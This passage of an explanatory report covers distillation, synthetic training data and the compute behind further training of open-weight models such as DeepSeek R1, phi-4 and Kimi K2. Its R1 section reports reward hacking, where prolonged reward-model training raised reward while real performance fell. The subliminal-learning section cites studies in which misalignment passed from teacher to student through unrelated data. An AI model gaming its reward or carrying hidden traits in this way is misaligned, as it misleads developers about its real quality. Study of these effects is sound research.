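| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 56.6 |
| LIMO | several models and people | 817 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 48.0 | 66.7 |

Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in those columns mean little. But training on 817 examples raised the model's score from about five correct answers to about 17.

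A method called budget forcing, applied while the model answers, raised s1's AIME score further, from 50.0 to 56.7. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, the researchers suppressed the stop and added the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. The gain flattened out after extending the reasoning this way about six times, and more extensions could send the model into repetitive loops.

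The choice of examples strongly affected the student's scores. Muennighoff's group trained one student on 1,000 traces picked at random, which scored 36.7 on AIME, and another on 1,000 picked only for variety of subject, which scored 26.7. Ye and colleagues took 500 problems and sorted the available solutions into five grades of quality. Students trained on the best grade beat those trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH-500. Harder problems helped by a similar amount. With R1 writing all the solutions, a student trained on 500 past AIME problems scored 51.5 on AIME 2024, 16 points more than one trained on 500 easy problems. Some of that gap may be due to familiarity, because old AIME papers are good practice for a new one. The s1 and LIMO candidate pools also included past AIME problems.

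### Was the ability already there?

A few hundred worked solutions cannot contain much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model has already seen a great deal of reasoning during pre-training on trillions of tokens, so the ability "is already present" and fine-tuning just activates it. Ye and colleagues propose nearly the same explanation, which they call the LIMO hypothesis, but add that the model must have room to reason at length when it answers.

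If this is right, the same examples should do little for a base model that learned less in pre-training. Ye's group tested this by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the Qwen2.5 model, but its pre-training data were poorer, especially in mathematics and code. After training, it scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and about 60 on MATH-500, against 57.1 and 94.8 for the newer model. The examples therefore added at most ten points on AIME to the older model, compared with about 40 to the newer one. This is the best single piece of evidence for the explanation, but it covers only one pair of models, and their instruction tuning also differed.

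Training without a teacher gives a second line of evidence. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, which it also used for distillation. The run took more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts. Without training on any traces from R1, the model reached 47.0 on AIME 2024, close to the s1 model's 50.0. Similar scores from two very different kinds of training on closely related starting models are what one would expect if the base model determined the score.

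DeepSeek also checked whether the base might have learned to reason from other models' traces on the web. It applied the same reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 mathematics model from August 2024, before OpenAI had released its first reasoning model. The model then scored 22.3 on AIME 2024, against 7.9 for the instruction-tuned version. So a base can have some of this ability without training on any reasoning traces. How much newer bases learned from other models' text is harder to establish. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages it used to pre-train R1's base, and thinks the base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

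In the s1 experiments, training on all 59,000 traces instead of the chosen 1,000 raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 53.3, a difference of one question, and took 394 GPU-hours instead of seven. The researchers' 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the test could have missed a real gain. Still, if the traces were teaching the model mathematics, 59 times as many should have produced a clearer improvement.

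This explanation does not easily account for DeepSeek's score of 72.6 on AIME, which came from distilling 800,000 samples into the same 32-billion-parameter base. That is about 25 points higher than reinforcement learning achieved, and the distilled model also did better on GPQA (62.1 against 55.0) and LiveCodeBench (57.2 against 40.2). Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever reach that level. Results from smaller models raise the same doubt. DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning on 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the models fell into repetition as their answers grew longer. Yet a 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's traces scored 55.5.

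The evidence suggests that the base model largely determines what a few hundred examples can achieve, and that a large set of traces from a strong teacher adds something that trial and error at the same scale did not find. This fits the evidence better than the stronger claim that reasoning ability is latent in the pre-trained weights. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates the stronger claim, but it relies on the s1 result and adds no new test. One could defend that claim by saying that a strong teacher draws out more of what was latent, but this makes it very hard to refute, since any skill a model acquires by fine-tuning would count as latent after the fact.

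Although distillation beat reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's comparison, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* notes that reinforcement learning often does better, and that developers commonly run it after fine-tuning. DeepSeek expected that a reinforcement learning stage could substantially improve its students, and Alibaba's distilled Qwen3 student did improve with one.

### What a $450 training run leaves out

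NovaSky's $450 price is real, but it covers the final fine-tuning run and apparently nothing else. The model card, *Sky T1 32B Preview*, gives the training time as 19 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 152 GPU-hours, which works out to about $3 per GPU-hour. By the same accounting, s1's seven GPU-hours cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumes for a similar chip.

The largest missing item is the base model. If Alibaba pre-trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on half as much text as it used for Qwen3, the formula gives about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. Ye and colleagues limited their examples to 16,384 tokens each, so one pass over all 817 takes at most 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of that estimate.

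The teacher, R1, also had to be trained. DeepSeek pre-trained the model underneath R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token, using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Turning that model into R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the price DeepSeek assumed. R1's students benefited from both runs. Training the 32-billion-parameter student itself took at most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the compute used for pre-training alone.

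Collecting and choosing the data also takes computation, sometimes a lot even when the final dataset is small. DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU-hours to create its fine-tuning datasets, a figure that probably includes the 800,000 samples. Ye's group used a 7-billion-parameter model to filter out easy problems from tens of millions of candidates, allowing it several attempts at each. Even one 500-token attempt at each of ten million problems would take about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, at least 27 times as much as a training pass over the 817 examples the group kept.

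The advertised figures are not false, because a team that can download the base model and buy or download the traces pays only for the last step. That cost determines who can do it. But $450 is not the price of the capability, since $450 of fine-tuning would not have produced it from a weak base. Gudibande and colleagues reached the same view in 2023, arguing that imitation is useful to a developer who already has a strong enough base model.

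### Where the method stops working

Fine-tuning on traces can damage skills that the traces do not cover. The student that Ye's group trained on OpenThoughts improved on competition mathematics but scored lower than before on GPQA (42.9, down from 48.0) and on a new set of primary-school problems in Chinese (39.0, down from 56.7). A dataset of 100,000 shorter mathematics solutions did worse, cutting the average over ten tests from 49.9 to 32.3. Training on the LIMO examples, which contained no Chinese, raised the primary-school score to 76.2 and improved the score on every other test. Transfer to unfamiliar problems is therefore possible, and careful selection of examples seems to help, but the unfamiliar tests were mostly mathematics, and Ye's group designed several of them and chose the comparison datasets.

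Facts are still a harder case, as they were in 2023. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 reasoning models, including R1's students, in experiments that ran until March 2026. The researchers made the students think longer by adding "Wait" up to 12 times. They concluded that longer thinking does not yet help on tasks that depend on knowledge. This makes sense because thinking longer lets a model recheck a calculation but doesn't supply a fact it never learned.

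*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that student models can also inherit part of a teacher's inefficiency by reproducing its long and unnecessary reasoning. The extra reasoning makes each answer more expensive to generate, which offsets some of the money the developer saved on training.

The gap is widest on long agentic tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares small models on a range of such benchmarks, including fixing real software and working at the command line. R1's 7-billion-parameter student, which had scored 55.5 on AIME, averaged 0.5 out of 100. OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model from the OpenThoughts project, averaged 0.6. Traces of mathematical reasoning evidently do not teach a model to act, observe the result and act again.

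Training on the right material changes this, and it brought the clearest progress for small models in 2026. The project's own agent model, OpenThinker-Agent-v1, averaged 16.4, and Nemotron-Terminal-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 26.0. These are large gains from almost nothing, but Nemotron-Terminal-8B's scores on individual benchmarks ranged from about 11 to 60, so even the better model fails most tasks on most benchmarks.

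DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that it had improved little on its predecessor at software engineering, so its students could hardly have done well at either. A student's level depends heavily on its teacher's. In DeepSeek's results, every student scored below R1 on every test, and s1 scored below its Gemini teacher's 60.0 on AIME 2024. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, both 32-billion-parameter students, each learned from about 17,000 examples. On the same test, Sky-T1 scored 43.3 to its teacher's 50.0, and Bespoke-32B scored 63.3 to its teacher R1's 79.8. Muennighoff's group likewise got a better model from a later version of its dataset, for which R1 wrote the traces.

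A student can sometimes score slightly higher than its teacher. In NovaSky's own tests, Sky-T1 beat its teacher by 56.8 to 52.5 on GPQA and by less than a point on the hardest programming problems. But these are small margins over a modest teacher, and R1's students made no comparable gains over R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond what existing models can do may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

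## Synthetic training data made by other models

A student fine-tuned on a teacher's answers learns to answer like the teacher. Developers also use models to prepare other kinds of training data at every stage of training. These models write new text, rewrite web pages, grade answers and filter out useless documents. They need not be stronger than the model trained on the data, and much of the knowledge in the data may come from human text.

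### Writing new text and rewriting old text

Some early synthetic training data consisted of textbooks written by a strong model. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained on about 20 billion tokens of generated "textbook-like" text on 20,000 chosen topics. The only human-written part of its training data was 6 billion tokens of code. All the facts in such textbooks come from the generating model, so this method is close to distillation and needs a strong, expensive generator.

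Rephrasing uses a smaller model to rewrite existing web pages in another form, such as questions and answers, while keeping their facts. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, calls rephrasing the dominant approach of 2025 and lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using it or gaining from it.

### How Microsoft made phi-4's data

Microsoft's phi-4 combines both methods. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Models wrote or rewrote at least 55 per cent of those tokens.

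| Source | Share of training tokens | Distinct tokens | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The team made 50 types of synthetic data, each starting from "seeds". These were passages from web pages, books and code, or questions from forums. To choose the questions, the team had a model answer each one several times. They dropped a question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if none did, because it was too hard or ambiguous. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct.

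Models then turned the passages into exercises and discussions, criticised their own drafts and revised them. For programming, a model read existing code and wrote an instruction that could have produced it, and the team kept the pair only if code regenerated from that instruction closely matched the original. The team also ran synthetic code against tests. To pick out the best web pages, it had a language model label about a million examples, then trained small classifiers on those labels.

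Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text is easier to learn from because a model generates each token from the ones before it. A person's written solution to a mathematics problem may instead begin with the final answer, which a model reading from left to right cannot predict. In the team's tests, though, questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones, and small errors in the human material used as a seed could badly damage the text derived from it.

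Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which the report calls its teacher, by 56.1 to 50.6 on GPQA and by 80.4 to 74.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also did well on American school mathematics contests held after the team had finished collecting data, so leaked test questions can't explain those results. Abdin and colleagues conclude that their methods go beyond distillation. That is plausible, because answers that have passed a vote or a test are more accurate than the teacher's average answer. But phi-4 trailed GPT-4o on programming and general knowledge, and scored 3.0 to GPT-4o's 39.4 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

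Size explains much of that last gap, since a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters scored only 5.4. An experiment with a 13-billion-parameter model gives better evidence about synthetic data. When trained on synthetic text alone, the model matched or beat the earlier phi-3-medium on seven tests but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the deficit shrank to 7.7 points. The team therefore kept ordinary web text in phi-4's mixture, although mixtures with more synthetic text scored slightly better on average.

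### What generation costs

Writing a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter, and no backward pass. Developers often generate several candidates and keep the best one, which multiplies the work:

generation compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens kept × candidates written per example kept

This leaves out the computation for reading the prompts and for grading the candidates, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

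Abdin and colleagues report about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text. Suppose a generator with 32 billion active parameters wrote four candidates for each one kept. By the formula, generation would have taken 2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^11) × 4, or about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Pre-training phi-4 took about 6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so generation would have added 12 per cent to the pre-training compute.

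Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training, or 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch does not show its calculation, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. By the formula, Epoch's figure would fit a generator with about 260 billion active parameters if Microsoft kept all the generated text, or 65 billion if it kept a quarter. Epoch calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case because so much of its data was synthetic. President Biden's executive order, unlike the EU rules, did not count compute used to generate synthetic data.

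Developers can spread the cost of synthetic text by training on it repeatedly. Microsoft generated each synthetic token once and trained on it almost 14 times. In smaller experiments, a model that trained on the same synthetic text 12 times did better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, than one that trained on it four times and used the rest of its training tokens for fresh web pages.

### How much training compute it saves

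DatologyAI measured how many training tokens synthetic data saves by training models with the same architecture on different data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a collection of lightly filtered web text, averaged 56.6 per cent on 14 tests. Trained on a mixture of 60 per cent RedPajama and 40 per cent BeyondWeb's rephrased text, the same model design reached that score after 23.2 billion tokens, 7.7 times fewer. A model trained with Nemotron-Synth, a rival synthetic collection from Nvidia, needed 180 billion tokens to reach a score that the BeyondWeb mixture reached with 66.2 billion, 2.7 times fewer.

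These factors leave out the compute used for rephrasing. Training on 180 billion tokens takes 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and training on 23.2 billion takes 1.1 × 10^21. If an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic 40 per cent of the smaller set, that adds 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP by the formula, or about twice that if the model also had to read source pages of equal length. Including rephrasing, total compute still falls by a factor of six or seven.

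When a small model trains on many tokens, generating the synthetic data can take more compute than the training. DatologyAI also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Having an 8-billion-parameter model write 400 billion of those tokens would take 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer would do this only if it could reuse the text for other models or badly wanted a small model that is cheap to run.

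The 7.7 figure also overstates the benefit of rephrasing, because DatologyAI rephrased carefully selected pages and compared the result with a lightly filtered collection. The company sells data preparation, so it has an interest in the result. Its smaller experiments are better controlled. Each trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. Half of the tokens were good web text (or, in the continuation test, half-paragraphs of it), and the other half varied.

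| Second half of the training data | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5 |
| 10 billion more tokens of web text | 46.2 |
| A model's continuations of the web text | 46.2 |
| A model's summaries of the web text | 46.7 |
| Textbooks, blog posts and stories by a larger model | 47.1 |
| The web text, rephrased | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb's rephrased text | 50.4 |

Rephrasing the same pages helped more than doubling the number of real pages did. The facts were identical, so the gain must come mostly from the form of the text, though the rephrasing model may have added some information that wasn't in the originals.

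The rephrasing model does not have to be very good. Data rephrased by models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters led to scores of 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2. Among four models from different developers, the one with the lowest test scores, OLMo-2-7B, produced the best training data. A developer can therefore make useful synthetic data without access to a frontier model, whereas in distillation a weak teacher limits the student. But the tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions for small models, and the result may not hold for advanced reasoning.

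Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found that rephrasing text also helped a model learn facts. In *Kimi K2* (2025), its team continued training an early version of the model on encyclopaedia text. Training on the original text ten times gave a score of 23.8 per cent on SimpleQA. Training on one rephrased version ten times gave 27.4 per cent, and training once on each of ten different rephrasings gave 28.9 per cent. In the full training run, Moonshot rephrased each body of text at most twice. It warns that invented facts and unintended toxicity remain problems when developers extend the method to new subjects or much larger scales.

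### Generated tools, tasks and graders

Web pages contain few examples of a model using tools over many steps, so Moonshot built a setting where models could produce them. It collected more than 3,000 descriptions of real tools from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had models invent over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools. For each agent, a model wrote tasks and a rubric that defined success and specified which tools the agent should use.

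Moonshot then used other models to simulate the rest of each interaction. One simulated a user with a particular conversational style. Another simulated the tools, returning results, keeping track of earlier changes and sometimes producing failures. A judge model compared each completed attempt with the rubric, and Moonshot trained only on the attempts that passed, which gave it tens of thousands of examples. Because a simulated tool may behave differently from a real one, Moonshot also used real software environments, especially for programming, where it could run test suites to check whether the agent had succeeded.

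This data can take very little compute to make. Suppose a developer generates a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keeps 100,000 of them. A generator of K2's size, with 32 billion active parameters, would use about 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.02 per cent of the 3 × 10^24 that pre-training K2 took. The simulated users and tools would add to this, but the total would still be a tiny share of pre-training compute. Epoch argues that FLOP-counting rules capture the compute behind such environments poorly. A larger problem is that even a complete count would be tiny compared with the data's effect on what the model can do.

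Companies that train their own models from scratch also use other developers' output. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first foundation model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final training phase used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Technical notes by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, place that data in the first round of fine-tuning, at the start of post-training. Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. The model card lists data that was "synthetically generated or augmented", which is consistent with both accounts but doesn't name the models that generated it. Inkling was pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens, so the data from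 other models probably accounts for a small part of its ability. Inkling still depends partly on Moonshot's computation, even though it shares no weights with Kimi K2.5.

### Whether models degrade when they train on model output

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about synthetic data. They described "model collapse", in which each new model trains on the previous one's output, rare material disappears first, and later models drift away from human writing. For example, if a phrase occurs in one sentence in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand sentences has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A model trained on a sample without the phrase is unlikely to produce it, so the phrase will probably be missing from the next model's training data too. Larger samples only move the problem to rarer phrases.

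The usual reply is that developers do not train on model output alone. Suppose each generation of models produces rare material 10 per cent less often than it appeared in the training data. After ten generations, each trained only on the previous one's output, rare material would appear about 35 per cent as often as in human text, and it would keep declining. If 60 per cent of every generation's data is the original human text, as in BeyondWeb's mixture, the loss stops compounding and the frequency settles at about 84 per cent of the original.

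Real training runs mostly support the reply. Qwen3's scores show no sign of collapse, although earlier Qwen models generated part of its training text. But phi-4's ablations do show a loss of the predicted kind, as the model trained without web text did worse at recalling facts and better at nearly everything else. Variety within the synthetic data also matters. When DatologyAI trained its 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, mixtures that relied on a single style of synthetic text helped early and then fell behind, while BeyondWeb's more varied mixture kept improving.

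Neither the phi-4 nor the BeyondWeb experiments ran through several generations, so they can't show what happens in the long run. The reply also depends on developers being able to tell human text from model output. That will become harder as model-written text makes up more of the web, and developers may have to rely on older collections for text they are sure people wrote.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

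Synthetic data can also pass on a model's preferences, even when the text is unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a copy of the original model (the student) on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. It often names cats, although it has never seen the instruction. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student whose teacher loved owls also brings them up in answers to everyday questions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, also passed from teacher to student.

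Cloud's group found the effect when teacher and student were copies of the same model, but not when they had started from different random weights. In a simplified version of their mathematical explanation, the student has parameters w and the teacher has parameters w + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its preference for cats. On any text, even numbers, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J × d, where J records how much each output responds to each parameter. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of Jᵀ × J × d. The overlap between that step and d is proportional to the squared length of J × d, which cannot be negative. So a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any subject never moves the student away from the teacher's other traits, and usually moves it closer.

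The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the student's parameters then affect its outputs differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, as expected if the signal depended on accidental details of one network.

Results in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) complicate this account. The researchers trained thousands of students on number lists, using the small open models Pythia and OLMo. For each condition, they counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student, and measured the rise in that probability among them.

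| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it is far weaker. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so they may overstate what would happen in practice.

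Tang and colleagues also disagree with Nief's group about how robust the effect is. Nief's group used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when the researchers left them out. The untrained model named wolves in 8.9 per cent. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, in a model about a fortieth of the size. Both results can be right, and neither is strong evidence about frontier models.

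Two cases more realistic than number lists give greater reason for concern. Tang and colleagues cite studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. They also tested on-policy distillation, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, although the researchers had removed bears from the training text. In tests with the small Pythia models, most of the transfer vanished when they also excluded animal names from the probabilities that the student learned to match. Much of the signal had been in the probabilities the teacher gave to words that neither model wrote.

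## Further training of open-weight models

A developer who downloads an open-weight model starts with everything trained into it, whereas a student model learns only from its teacher's text or probabilities and usually misses some of the teacher's abilities. The compute that developers add to an open-weight model ranges from a few trillion operations to several times the amount used to train the original.

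### What a developer can do with the weights

DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, is useful for comparison because the sizes of the model and its training dataset are public. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them on each token, and took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train.

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. For each one the computer must store a proposed change and usually two running averages of past changes, so training needs several times as much memory as running the model. Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, avoid most of that. The developer freezes each large table of weights W, trains two thin tables, A and B, and adds their product to it:

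new weights = W + B × A

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. Adapters of rank 16 (B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows) hold 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. They reduce FLOP by much less. About half of the backward pass carries the error signal back through the layers, and the other half computes the change to each weight. Adapters nearly eliminate the second half, so training takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six. Adapters matter mostly because they let people with modest hardware train large models.

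In continued pre-training, the developer resumes training the model to predict the next token, using new text that usually comes from one field, such as code or medicine. The formula for pre-training applies unchanged.

Weight merging involves no training at all. A developer takes two derivatives of the same base and averages them, parameter by parameter:

merged weight = α × weight in model 1 + (1 − α) × weight in model 2

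Averaging the weights of a derivative that is good at mathematics and one that is good at code may produce a model that keeps much of both skills. The result may also be worse than either, so people try several values of the mixing weight α and test each one. The two models normally need a common ancestor, because corresponding parameters do not serve the same purposes in networks that started from different random weights.

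The table applies each method to V3. The fine-tuning row uses the dataset that Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* describes for a supervised stage of R1's training. The dataset has 800,000 samples averaging perhaps 8,000 tokens each.

| Change to V3 | FLOP | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging two derivatives | 2 × 10^12 | less than a trillionth |
| Training adapters on 10,000 examples of 10,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10^19 | 0.0005% |
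| Fine-tuning all weights on 800,000 samples, two passes | 2.8 × 10^21 | 0.09% |
| Continued pre-training on a trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^23 | 7% |

A single A100 at its rated speed could do the arithmetic for the merge in less than a hundredth of a second, although loading the weights would take far longer. The merged model therefore benefits from the compute used to train two models, while the merge itself adds almost no compute.

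### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the model generates its own training text, and only the developer knows how much it generated. DeepSeek published enough detail to calculate the cost.

The company first trained R1-Zero, which started from V3's base model and saw no examples of worked reasoning. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Simple rules gave a reward for a correct result and for the right layout. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the others in its group:

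score of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. A cap on each change and a penalty for drifting too far from a recent version of the model keep training stable.

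The base model matters so much because if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves 15.6 per cent of a set of problems will get at least one answer right in about 93 per cent of groups of 16, compared with only 15 per cent for a model that solves 1 per cent. Epoch AI makes the same point in general terms and concludes that getting a strong, cheap base model like V3 was most of the difficulty.

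On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question, the model scored 86.7 per cent. Part of the rise came from allowing longer answers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and score jumped.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model to make R1. It fine-tuned that model on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a larger set and finished with another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400 steps it also used reward models, which grade answers that no rule can check, such as general advice. DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training taught the model to earn higher reward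 without giving better answers. In one experiment the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

V3 as released had ordinary post-training on the same base, so comparing it with R1 comes close to isolating what reasoning training added.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
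| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The gains are largest on tasks where a rule can check the answer and small on tasks that depend on remembered facts. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the modest result on real software tasks to a shortage of reinforcement-learning data for them.

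### What R1's reinforcement learning cost

The full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, according to the DeepSeek paper quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). At $2 an hour that comes to $5.6 million, close to the $5.5 million in Graphcore Research's *DeepSeek-V3 & DeepSeek-R1 Technical Reports*. DeepSeek reports a further 101,000 hours ($202,000 at the same price) for training R1-Zero, 5,000 ($10,000) for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 ($82,000) for training R1. Together these steps added about 5 per cent to V3's GPU time. The figures exclude staff costs and trial runs with a smaller model on other chips.

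The best-known estimate of R1-Zero's compute is much higher. In their joint article on compute-based policy, Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind policy team put its reinforcement learning at one-fifth of V3's pre-training compute, with AIME rising from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps. One-fifth matches Epoch's earlier calculation of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which used this formula:

reinforcement learning compute ≈ 8 × active parameters × tokens written

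V3's attention mechanism requires an unusually large amount of arithmetic. Generating a token takes about four operations per active parameter, and the backward pass takes another four. Epoch assumed answers of 4,000 tokens but had to guess how many the model generated at each step. It used figures from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, or 65,536 answers in total. Epoch called the number of answers per step the biggest uncertainty in its estimate.

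DeepSeek later gave the number as 512. With that figure and the full 10,400 steps, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of pre-training. An estimate based on GPU-hours is higher. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips achieve 5 to 20 per cent of their rated speed in reinforcement learning. At those speeds, 101,000 hours would give between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5 to 2 per cent of pre-training. Answers longer than 4,000 tokens could explain much of the gap between the two estimates. Both are far below one-fifth, and even at the full rated speed given in that article, the chips could have done only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in the time.

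The correction strengthens the argument by Epoch and the DeepMind team that reasoning training yields far more capability per FLOP than pre-training. R1-Zero achieved its gain with roughly a tenth or less of the compute they had attributed to it.

Reinforcement learning on small models costs even less. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists 3,800 A100-hours and about $4,500 for DeepScaleR, which builds on a DeepSeek model. It lists 96 hours on a cheaper chip for Open-RS3. Even if the chips ran at full rated speed, DeepScaleR's training would have used 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU's lowest threshold.

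The quality of the reward can matter as much as the number of GPU-hours. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained an agent that researches questions and writes reports, using three GPU-hours of fine-tuning and 750 of reinforcement learning. The total cost was about $1,700, including $180 in fees for online services. The paper compares this with more than $30,000 for DR Tulu, a similar agent, and credits the saving to more detailed grading, which let training stop after 140 steps instead of 1,900. It reports competitive performance, so a FLOP count would be a poor guide to which agent is more capable.

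### When the added training outweighs the base

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released the coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying which model it was built on. Users found that the base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot confirmed this in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), adding that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026).

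The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. Cursor chose it after testing candidates on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, then continued pre-training it on text that was mostly code. To test whether this stage helped, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it.

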